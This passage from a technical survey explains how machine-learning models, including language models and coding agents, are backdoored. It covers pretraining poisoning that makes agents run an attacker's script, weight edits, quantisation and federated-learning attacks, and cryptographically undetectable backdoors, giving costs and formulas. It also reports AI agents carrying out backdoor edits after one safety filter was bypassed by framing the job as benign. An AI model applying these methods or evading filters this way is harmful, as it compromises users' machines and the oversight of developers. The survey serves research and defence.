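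Averaged across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the unlabelled images, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. Because training is slow, each combination had only eight attempts, so the averages are more reliable than the individual results. An attacker who knew none of the labelled images needed to control about 1% of the unlabelled images to succeed roughly half the time.

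The best training methods were also the most vulnerable. The attack rarely worked on older methods, which reached about 60% accuracy. Carlini suspects that better methods extract more from the unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. Reviewing all the images by hand would help, but people use unlabelled data mainly to avoid that work.

This attack has no trigger, so it is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor. But it shows that when a model supplies the labels, an attacker can influence them by choosing the inputs. The method relies on a network training on its own changing predictions, so it would not work the same way against a student that learns from a fixed teacher.

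### Poisoned documents in language model training

Developers train a language model in two main phases. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into a useful assistant. An outsider has a much better chance of getting text into the web data than into the post-training datasets.

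Souly and colleagues pre-trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. One hundred documents were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

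Gibberish is an easy target behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. A real attacker would usually want a more specific behaviour that survives post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that poisons only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the Qwen3 architecture and about 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. When the backdoored agent encounters the trigger, it downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, this fixed command lets them do almost anything on the user's computer.

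They tried two triggers. One is a rare string, which the attacker must later place somewhere the agent will read it. The other is any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's own staff would supply without the attacker's help.

Hu and colleagues also tried two kinds of poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as changelogs and forum answers, and stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. The second kind worked much better, with a success rate of 92.7% for the file path in the largest model, against 3.2% for the imitated conversations. They suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false claim the model has learned.

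Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times, and the 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once. They also report how often a single response contained the command. The table shows both measures after all post-training, for poison in the form of statements.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 responses | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, single response |
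|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every response had the same independent chance $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If one success among repeated responses is enough to count, a 5% chance per response would become 81%. If every request had the same 50.9% chance per response, practically all of them should succeed at least once, so the measured 92.7% means that the backdoor responds to some requests far more readily than to others. Hu and colleagues argue for counting any success because an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger, but 50.9% is the figure to compare with the other success rates here.

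The gap between the two triggers may also be partly due to the test requests. In the file-path tests, users wanted help setting up systems, and at least one asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was close to what they wanted. The researchers excluded requests to download or install anything from the rare-string tests. Clean models never produced the malicious command on either set. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent, but those tests used general terminal tasks and the rare-string tasks, not setup requests with another company's path. The false trigger rate could be higher for setup requests in general.

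The finding that clean post-training does not remove the backdoor looks solid. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 30% of requests after pre-training, counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This rose to 92% once the model had learned the conversation format, and later stages of post-training hardly changed it. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would therefore underestimate the problem. Success also rose with model size for both triggers, although nobody has shown that this continues beyond 4 billion parameters.

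### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Souly and colleagues give the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. Besides the gibberish experiments, they continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger.

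*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of training data that was poisoned mattered in an attack that changes a model's general attitude to something. A reader suggested that clean data counteracts such a broad change but not a rare trigger.

A simple calculation shows why this could be right. Suppose the training data contains $m$ poisoned examples with the trigger and $c$ clean examples that also contain it but show normal behaviour. If the model has no other way to tell them apart, it minimises its loss by showing the target behaviour with probability

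$$\frac{m}{m+c}$$

If nobody else uses the trigger, $c$ is zero and the best response is always the target behaviour, however much other text there is. The attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. If the trigger is common, $c$ grows with the dataset, and the attacker has to add proportionally more poisoned examples to keep the same probability of the target behaviour. For example, if one clean document in a million contains the trigger and the attacker adds 250 poisoned ones, that probability is 71% in a dataset of 100 million documents but 2% in one of 10 billion. This is only a rough guide, because real models can usually find other differences between poisoned and clean examples.

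Results on later clean training fit the same explanation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It worked over 90% of the time but stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Preference data from the same public collection had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. A likely reason is that this data is about harmful requests, so it contradicts the first backdoor fairly directly but has nothing to do with terminal commands.

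In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested poison with no trigger, which made models prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was under 3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more. The absence of a trigger may explain these opposite results, but the experiments also differ in many other ways. Later clean training can weaken a backdoor even when its trigger is rare, as Souly and colleagues saw happen slowly with the switch to German.

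It would be a mistake to treat 250 documents as the standard price of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried 250 in five runs, covering both triggers and all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the malicious command. Their main experiments used around 500,000 documents. They also ran all three sizes with 50,000 documents and the rare string, giving the smaller models less training text:

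| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Requests with a success in 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this pattern. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs vary a lot. Three runs of the largest model with the full amount of poison scored between 3.8% and 20.0%. The largest model scored 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, slightly more than with 50,000, but that difference is probably also noise. The attack can evidently have some effect with very little poison, but these runs are too few to show how the required number of documents changes with model size. That number probably stays roughly constant for a given behaviour with a rare trigger, and is probably much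 higher for hard behaviours than for gibberish.

### What does it take to poison web data?

Most of these experiments assume that the poison gets into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would put it there. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images anew. Some of the domains have expired since the lists came out, so anyone can buy them and serve different images from the old addresses.

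"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied, with larger shares in older datasets, where more domains had expired.

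These prices cover only the images. The captions are fixed in the list, so the attacker has to look for domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks often need just 0.01% of the data, but also that the attack behind this figure assumes control of the captions as well. A working backdoor could therefore cost more than $60, though an ordinary person could probably still afford it.

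Their second attack targets datasets built from regular snapshots of a website. Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can change an article just before it is copied. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the change remains in the snapshot.

The maintainers of six of the ten image datasets later added checksums, which let users verify that an image has not changed since the list came out. This stops the first attack if users run the check, but it does not help when the malicious content is already on the page at the time of collection.

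Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data by multiplying three estimates: 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl had comments, 71.9% of comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of one open training pipeline. That gives a chance of 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. They give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting.

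The estimate could be too high or too low. An attacker can see which pages accept comments and skip the rest, in which case about 6,000 comments would be enough by the same figures. But Graf and colleagues tested posting only on copies of websites that they ran themselves, so their figures don't account for moderators and spam filters on real sites.

Using 250 as the goal is also a problem because 250 pages with a comment contain far less poison than 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the same calculation gives almost 400 million pages.

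Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Ordinary prose that states a rule as fact, the poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues, might therefore survive better than the gibberish kind, which needs only 250 documents.

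## What more can an attacker do who controls training, weights or code?

An attacker who trains the model, edits its weights or changes the software around it can test the backdoor before release and adjust it until it works. An outsider who contributes poisoned data usually cannot check what the model learned from it until the developer releases the model.

A victim who distrusts a model can fine-tune it on clean data, starting from the suspect weights, or retrain it from scratch, starting from random ones. Retraining from scratch removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights. But few users can afford to do this for a large model, and they often downloaded one to avoid the expense. So it usually matters more whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

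Many backdoors do, because clean data mostly changes the weights that clean data uses. Suppose a neuron reads the network's internal state $h$, computes an activation $a(h)$ and adds $a(h)\,d$ to a running total $r$ that later layers read. Here $d$ is a list of the neuron's output weights. Training changes $d$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\ell$, which is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d} = a(h)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}$$

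If the neuron reacts only to the trigger, $a(h)$ and the gradient are both close to zero on every clean example. Fine-tuning can still damage the backdoor, because other weights change and many training methods shrink all weights slightly at every step.

### Pre-trained models that stay backdoored

Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Dormant Backdoor* that research on pre-trained models has mostly treated clean fine-tuning as a defence. Kurita, Michel and Neubig had already shown the limits of this defence in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). Their attacker publishes a language model and knows what task the victim will fine-tune it for, but may not know the victim's data.

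The attacker needs weights $\theta$ for which the backdoor works after fine-tuning, not just before. Let $L_P$ be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_F$ the victim's fine-tuning loss. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta-\eta\nabla L_F(\theta)$ and changes $L_P$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, this change is positive and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned model with a penalty on such conflicts. They also changed the trigger words' embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the model) to resemble those of words typical of the target class. The triggers were rare words that hardly ever appeared in the victim's data, so fine-tuning left their embeddings almost unchanged. After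 fine-tuning, the trigger still made a sentiment classifier label practically every negative review as positive. The attack was less reliable against spam filters.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) extends the idea to image encoders. An encoder $e$ turns a picture into a list of features, and the victim trains a small classifier $c$ on those features. The attacker picks a reference picture $r$ from the target class and alters the encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same features as $r$:

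$$e(x^{*}) \approx e(r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c(e(x^{*})) \approx c(e(r))$$

The attacker never modifies $c$. If the victim's classifier correctly labels $r$ as a stop sign, for example, it will also label every triggered picture as a stop sign. One encoder can therefore pass a backdoor to many classifiers, as long as the attacker guesses a class that the victims will use. The attack worked on two real encoders, one from Google and the other OpenAI's CLIP. But the victim in these tests left the encoder unchanged and trained only the classifier, so the tests give little evidence about a victim who retrains the encoder too.

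Language model backdoors can also survive training meant to make a model safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave another. Neither fine-tuning on good behaviour nor reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, reliably removed the backdoor, which persisted most in the largest models.

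A backdoor in a coding agent can make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's report on post-training supply chains, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to remote code execution. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that report, describes an experiment with poisoned checkpoints.

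Their attacker controls the fine-tuning data and method, publishes the resulting model and has no control after that. The backdoored models were versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, the agent was supposed to delete its working directory, leak the user's commands or open the computer to a remote attacker. On five code repositories outside the training data, the attack worked in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the action.

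These rates required a large share of poison. Syros and colleagues used one poisoned example for every two ordinary ones and added a matching clean example for each poisoned one, so poison made up a quarter of the whole set. When they halved the ratio of poisoned to ordinary examples, success fell to between 33% and 63%. At 10% or less, which they tried for one of the three actions, the attack never worked on the new repositories. An outsider could hardly expect to supply a quarter of someone's fine-tuning data, but a person who publishes a model can use as much poison as necessary. The attack used only around 1,200 poisoned examples, though, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their number from that of their share.

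Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding tasks, so Syros and colleagues repaired them with a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger. On one benchmark, the smaller model ended up scoring higher than the original, which gives people a reason to download it. Syros and colleagues conclude that training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence. This goes beyond their evidence, because the attacker chose the repair step and it lasted at most 22 updates, while a victim might train for much longer on different tasks.

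The backdoor worked on new repositories only if the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger and the malicious action in its written reasoning. Without those mentions, its success rate there fell to between 0% and 1%. Anyone who reads the agent's reasoning could therefore notice the backdoor, though perhaps only after the command has run.

### Malicious training code

Most developers use other people's libraries for training. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider an attacker who can alter the part of a library that computes the loss. This attacker cannot see the victim's data, the code as it runs, or the finished model.

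The altered code takes some of the examples already in memory, adds the trigger and assigns the target label. It then computes a second loss on these copies and combines it with the first:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{main}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

An attacker who knows nothing about the model would have to guess a fixed $\alpha$. If it is too high, the network does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too low, the victim may notice poor accuracy. The code therefore recalculates the balance between the two losses during training, using their gradients.

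This is in effect the basic data poisoning attack, except that the poisoned examples exist only briefly in memory, so a search of the dataset would find nothing. The method worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a single pixel as the trigger. It also produced the network that counts faces and secretly identifies people, a backdoor that needs a second task that would be hard to specify with poisoned labels.

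If the victim retrains from scratch with the same library, its code will plant the backdoor again. Retraining from scratch with a clean library and clean data would produce a model with no backdoor. Fine-tuning the old model with a clean library is no different from fine-tuning any other backdoored model.

### Editing finished weights

An attacker can also insert a backdoor after training, for example by changing the weights in the memory of the computer that runs the model. Rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, so an attacker with a program on the same machine may be able to alter another program's data. In *TBT* (2020), Rakin, He and Fan assumed an attacker who can do this and who knows the network's architecture and weights. By flipping 84 of the 88 million bits that stored an image classifier's weights, they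 made it assign 92% of test images with the trigger to the target class.

The model file on disk stays clean, so neither a checksum of the file nor any test before deployment reveals the change. But reloading the model restores the original weights and removes the backdoor, so the attacker has to flip the bits again.

An attacker who can edit the model file directly has an easier job. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Lazarus, in which the attacker can modify a model before deployment but does not control the agent software or its instructions. The attacker could be an employee, an intruder with access to a company's storage, or anyone who uploads an altered copy to a public site. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea without human help in February 2026, and researchers at Microsoft then developed it.

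Large networks contain many neurons that hardly affect the output on ordinary inputs. Lazarus rewrites a few of them in the last block of the network, roughly one for each token of a malicious command. After the trigger appears, each rewritten neuron makes its own token the most likely one, and together they produce the command. A short command needs only six or seven neurons and can download and run a long program.

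The attack worked on all three models the researchers tried. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last block, and fitting the edit to 23 recorded sessions gave a success rate of at least 98.8%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the attack worked 51.0% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. The command never appeared in sessions without the trigger. One Nemotron test had 2,169 of these, so the false trigger rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. They were also ordinary sessions, which may not show how the model reacts to strings that resemble the trigger.

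These rates measure how often the model predicted a harmless test command in recorded sessions, so they do not show how often an agent acting freely would complete an attack. The command's exact format also matters, because agent software ignores commands it cannot parse. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B to produce the right format for several kinds of agent software, success ranged from 26% to 75%, and was 40% for a format that was not in the training data.

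The edits reduced ordinary performance only slightly. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions each solved 37. A buyer without the original for comparison would be unlikely to suspect anything from the lower score. Pogorelec reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

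Lazarus edits might survive clean fine-tuning well, because the chosen neurons barely activate on clean inputs and receive almost no gradient. This expectation is based only on the mechanism. A defender could also remove dormant neurons before fine-tuning, and retraining from scratch would erase the edit.

### Asking an AI agent to do it

An attacker using Lazarus still has to understand the method. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave most of the work to AI agents. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to backdoor vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The agents could inspect and edit the weights, run the model and receive scores on a hidden set of images, but they could not use gradients or search automatically for good edits. They also had no internet access, so they could not look up earlier attacks.

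The attacker in this scenario downloads an open model, has an agent edit it and publishes the result, knowing roughly what victims will use it for. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. It is intended to make models that screen images for unsafe content return a "safe" rating, and models that read documents return a fixed string chosen by the attacker.

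| Task | Models attacked | Attack success rate | Share of weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening images | 3 | 93% to 100% | 0.0003% to 0.023% |
| Reading documents | 2 | 78% to 100% | 0.003% to 0.014% |

Clean performance hardly changed, and every completed run cost less than $30. The backdoor also worked under moderation policies that the agents had not seen. The 78% comes from scanned receipts, where most failures involved tall, narrow images. Even when the attack failed, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's string instead of the right answer.

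The agents found more than one solution. To attack one image-screening model, Opus edited the final layer to favour the "safe" answer. Mythos changed the part that processes images, so that the rest of the model handled a picture with the trigger as if it were a blank grey square. The language model, which was not edited, therefore rated the picture as safe. Mythos's method is much like the one in *BadEncoder*, but it involves no training.

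A safety filter stopped one of the six image-screening runs. The others went ahead, perhaps because Dabholkar and colleagues had presented the job as benign weight editing. The agents still depended on a fairly elaborate setup that the researchers had built, but once somebody publishes such a setup, an attacker needs much less expertise.

In October, The Datatech Times reported another case in *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), based on the security company's announcement. Like the other two attacks, this one involves models whose weights anyone can download, but the announcement is weaker evidence than experiments with published success rates.

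Ordinary security software does little against edited weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which scanners can look for, from a conditional behaviour in the weights. But edits can leave unusual neurons, and Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for them without needing the original model. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

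If one model in a thousand carried such an edit, more than 99% of this detector's alarms would be false. The test was also rather easy, because all the edited models were versions of the same three models, and the detector had been trained on other versions of those three. An AI agent that inspected the TrojanMaxxing models identified all seven edited ones and flagged none of the clean ones, but seven is a small sample. Comparing a model with a trusted original is more reliable, because normal fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while these attacks change a few by a lot. Cryptographic backdoors, by contrast, are designed to stay hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights.

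### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Many users quantise a model before running it, rounding its weights to a small number of values to save memory. Rounding changes the function the network computes, which an attacker can exploit.

Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, so every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker trains a backdoored model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the unrounded model to behave normally, keeping every weight within its interval. One weight may go from 0.34 to 0.26, for example, and still round to 0.3. The published model ignores the trigger, but rounding it produces exactly the same weights as rounding the backdoored model.

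In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) used two widely used tools to test image classifiers with backdoors that become active only after a model is quantised. The trigger had no effect on the original models, and four backdoor defences failed to detect anything wrong with them. After standard 8-bit quantisation, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. A model could, for example, appear safe at full precision but write insecure code once quantised. This attack needs no trigger at the time of use, because the user activates it by quantising the model.

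The attacker needs to know roughly how the victim will quantise the model. Clean fine-tuning before quantisation might break the attack by pushing weights into neighbouring intervals, although small updates may leave many weights in their original intervals. Testing the quantised model instead of the original removes the attacker's main advantage, but the tester still has to find any trigger.

Quantisation can also destroy a backdoor if the attacker did not plan for it. Dabholkar and colleagues quantised their edited models to 4 and 8 bits. In one image-screening model the backdoor survived both, and in a document-reading model it still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also became much worse on clean inputs and sometimes produced gibberish. A user would probably notice that and might well go back to the unquantised version,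 where the backdoor still works.

### Architectures and compilers

An attacker who designs the network can build the backdoor into its structure. A simple version adds a second branch to the normal network $f_\theta$:

$$g_\theta(x) = f_\theta(x) + b(x), \qquad b(x) = 0 \text{ unless } x \text{ contains the trigger}$$

The branch $b$ has no trainable weights, only fixed operations such as taking maxima and differences of neighbouring pixels. Childress and colleagues describe an early example that responds to a checkerboard pattern. Such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch because replacing every weight in $\theta$ does not affect $b$. If the branch adds directly to the final scores and the victim keeps the classes in the same order, the attacker can also choose the target class.

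An attacker who controls a network's architecture can do things that no choice of weights allows. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch. A normal network keeps those users' computations separate at inference, whatever its weights are, but a malicious architecture can connect them. Childress and colleagues cite a backdoor that lets one user read, replace or subtly influence another user's output from the same batch.

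The extra operations are visible to anyone who examines the design, but people can miss them. In a user study cited by the survey, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. Pruning, which removes parts of a network that seem unimportant, can disable simple branches but is less effective against logic spread over several layers.

Reviewing the design does not help if the attacker controls the compiler, the program that translates a network into instructions for a particular processor. Childress and colleagues discuss ImpNet, a backdoor inserted during compilation. It reacts only to a very specific pattern of bits hidden in the input, so random testing has practically no chance of triggering it. The victim's data, training code, architecture and weights can all be clean. Retraining from scratch does not remove the backdoor if the victim compiles the new model with the same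 compiler, and finding it requires analysing the compiled program.

There is some evidence of suspicious architectures outside the laboratory. A scanner from the company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That total includes many kinds of problem. The scanner flagged some models as having architectural backdoors, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspicious branches.

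### Overwriting a shared model in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker is one of many participants, and the server averages their updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that averaging doesn't dilute a single participant's influence if the server accepts updates of any size.

Let $G$ be the shared model's weights at the start of a round. Each of $n$ participants sends back new weights $L_i$, and the server adds the average change to the shared model:

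$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G)$$

Participant $n$ is malicious and has trained a backdoored model $X$, starting from $G$ so that it still performs well on the main task. The attacker wants $G'$ to equal $X$. Putting $X$ on the left and solving for the attacker's submission gives

$$L_n = G + n(X-G) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(L_i - G)$$

The attacker cannot see the other participants' changes in the last term. Late in training, however, these changes are small and partly cancel each other out, so the attacker can ignore them and send

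$$L_n = G + n(X-G)$$

The server then divides the attacker's change by $n$, which exactly undoes the scaling:

$$G' = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(L_i - G)$$

The new shared model is the attacker's model plus the small improvement that the honest participants contributed.

Take $n=10$ and look at a single weight. Its shared value is 2.00, and the attacker wants it to be 2.50.

| Situation | Attacker sends | Sum of the nine honest changes | New shared value |
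|---|---|---|---|
| Late in training, no scaling | 2.50 | 0.09 | 2.059 |
| Late in training, change scaled by 10 | 7.00 | 0.09 | 2.509 |
| Early in training, change scaled by 10 | 7.00 | 1.80 | 2.680 |

Scaling moves the weight almost exactly to 2.50, unless the honest participants are still making large changes, whereas without scaling it moves only about a tenth of the way there. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ can increase the scaling factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works in the shared model.

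One malicious submission in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to 100%. In a word prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones achieved a success rate of 50%. Attackers who only poisoned their own training data and submitted the resulting updates unaltered needed 400 malicious participants to reach the same rate.

The server can limit the damage by capping the size of each update. If no update may be longer than $C$, one participant can move the shared model by at most $C/n$ per round. The attacker in the example submits an update ten times as large as the change it wants in the shared model, so a cap can be quite effective, though an attacker can stay below it by spreading the change over several rounds. The server could also look for suspicious updates, but many systems encrypt individual updates to protect participants' privacy.

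In federated learning, honest participants keep training the shared model after the attack, so the backdoor tends to fade unless the attacker takes part again. It should last longer if the honest participants' data is largely unrelated to the trigger.

### What the extra access buys

The most obvious gain is precision. An attacker who works on the weights can measure both successes and false triggers and correct either before publishing anything. Hu and colleagues' poisoned data produced a malicious command in at most 50.9% of single responses, while editing seven neurons in a larger model reached 98.8%. These figures are only loosely comparable because the commands and tests were different.

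The victim also has no poisoned examples to find. Malicious training code keeps them only in memory, and someone who downloads edited weights never receives any. A defender has to inspect the model or the software instead, which is much easier with a trusted copy for comparison. An attacker who owns the teacher has the same advantages, even when the student receives only the teacher's answers.

It is less clear that stronger access helps a backdoor survive retraining. A victim who retrains from scratch on the same poisoned dataset will get the backdoor back, as will one who keeps using a compromised library, architecture or compiler. A backdoor edited into the weights is easier to get rid of than one in the data, if the victim can retrain from scratch. The attacker gains most by compromising something the victim would not think of replacing. After finding a bad model, most people would look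 for new data or download different weights, then compile the replacement with the compiler they already have.

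## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect, and would it then pass to a student?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find certain backdoors. This is a stronger result than researchers usually mean when they call a backdoor hard to detect, which is that it got past the detectors they tried.

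Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved, and sells it by telling customers which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount they ask for.

### What "undetectable" means

In this framework, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$ and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can tell $\tilde h$ from a model $h$ that an honest training algorithm produced:

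$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The security parameter $n$ sets the length of the key, and a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The bound $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is negligible, meaning it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$.

A test for black-box undetectability may only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a test for white-box undetectability gets a full description of the model, including every weight. In both cases, triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise a simple accuracy check could expose the backdoor.

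### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography already assumes that there are.

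The attack works on any classifier:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary model $h$ and generates the two keys.
2. The attacker treats every input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ with room for a signature. In a loan application, $y$ and $\sigma$ could sit in the last digits of various numbers.
3. The attacker adds a circuit that uses the verification key to check whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature on $w$ and $y$.
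4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer encoded in $y$. Otherwise it returns whatever $h$ would have returned.
5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker picks $y$, signs $w$ and $y$ with the secret key, and writes $y$ and the signature into the input.

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer encoded in } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

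Activating the backdoor changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. The backdoor is black-box undetectable because a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ. It is also non-replicable, since someone who has seen thousands of signed applications still cannot produce another one, whereas anyone who sees a sticker on a stop sign can copy it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version without cryptography. It splits the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even, as specified by a secret list of $n$ bits. An input chosen without knowledge of the list passes with probability $2^{-n}$, and the attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who inspects the network can read the secret list, whereas the signature version contains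 only the verification key, which cannot be used to sign.

Inspecting the weights might still reveal that the model contains a signature checker. The user would then know about the backdoor but be unable to trigger it, and could try to remove the circuit. Fine-tuning is less likely to help because the circuit stays inactive on every input the user can produce, so its weights typically receive no gradient, like those of the trigger-only neuron in the previous section.

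They also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight slightly affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is exactly zero. A user would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, which use random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer of cosines:

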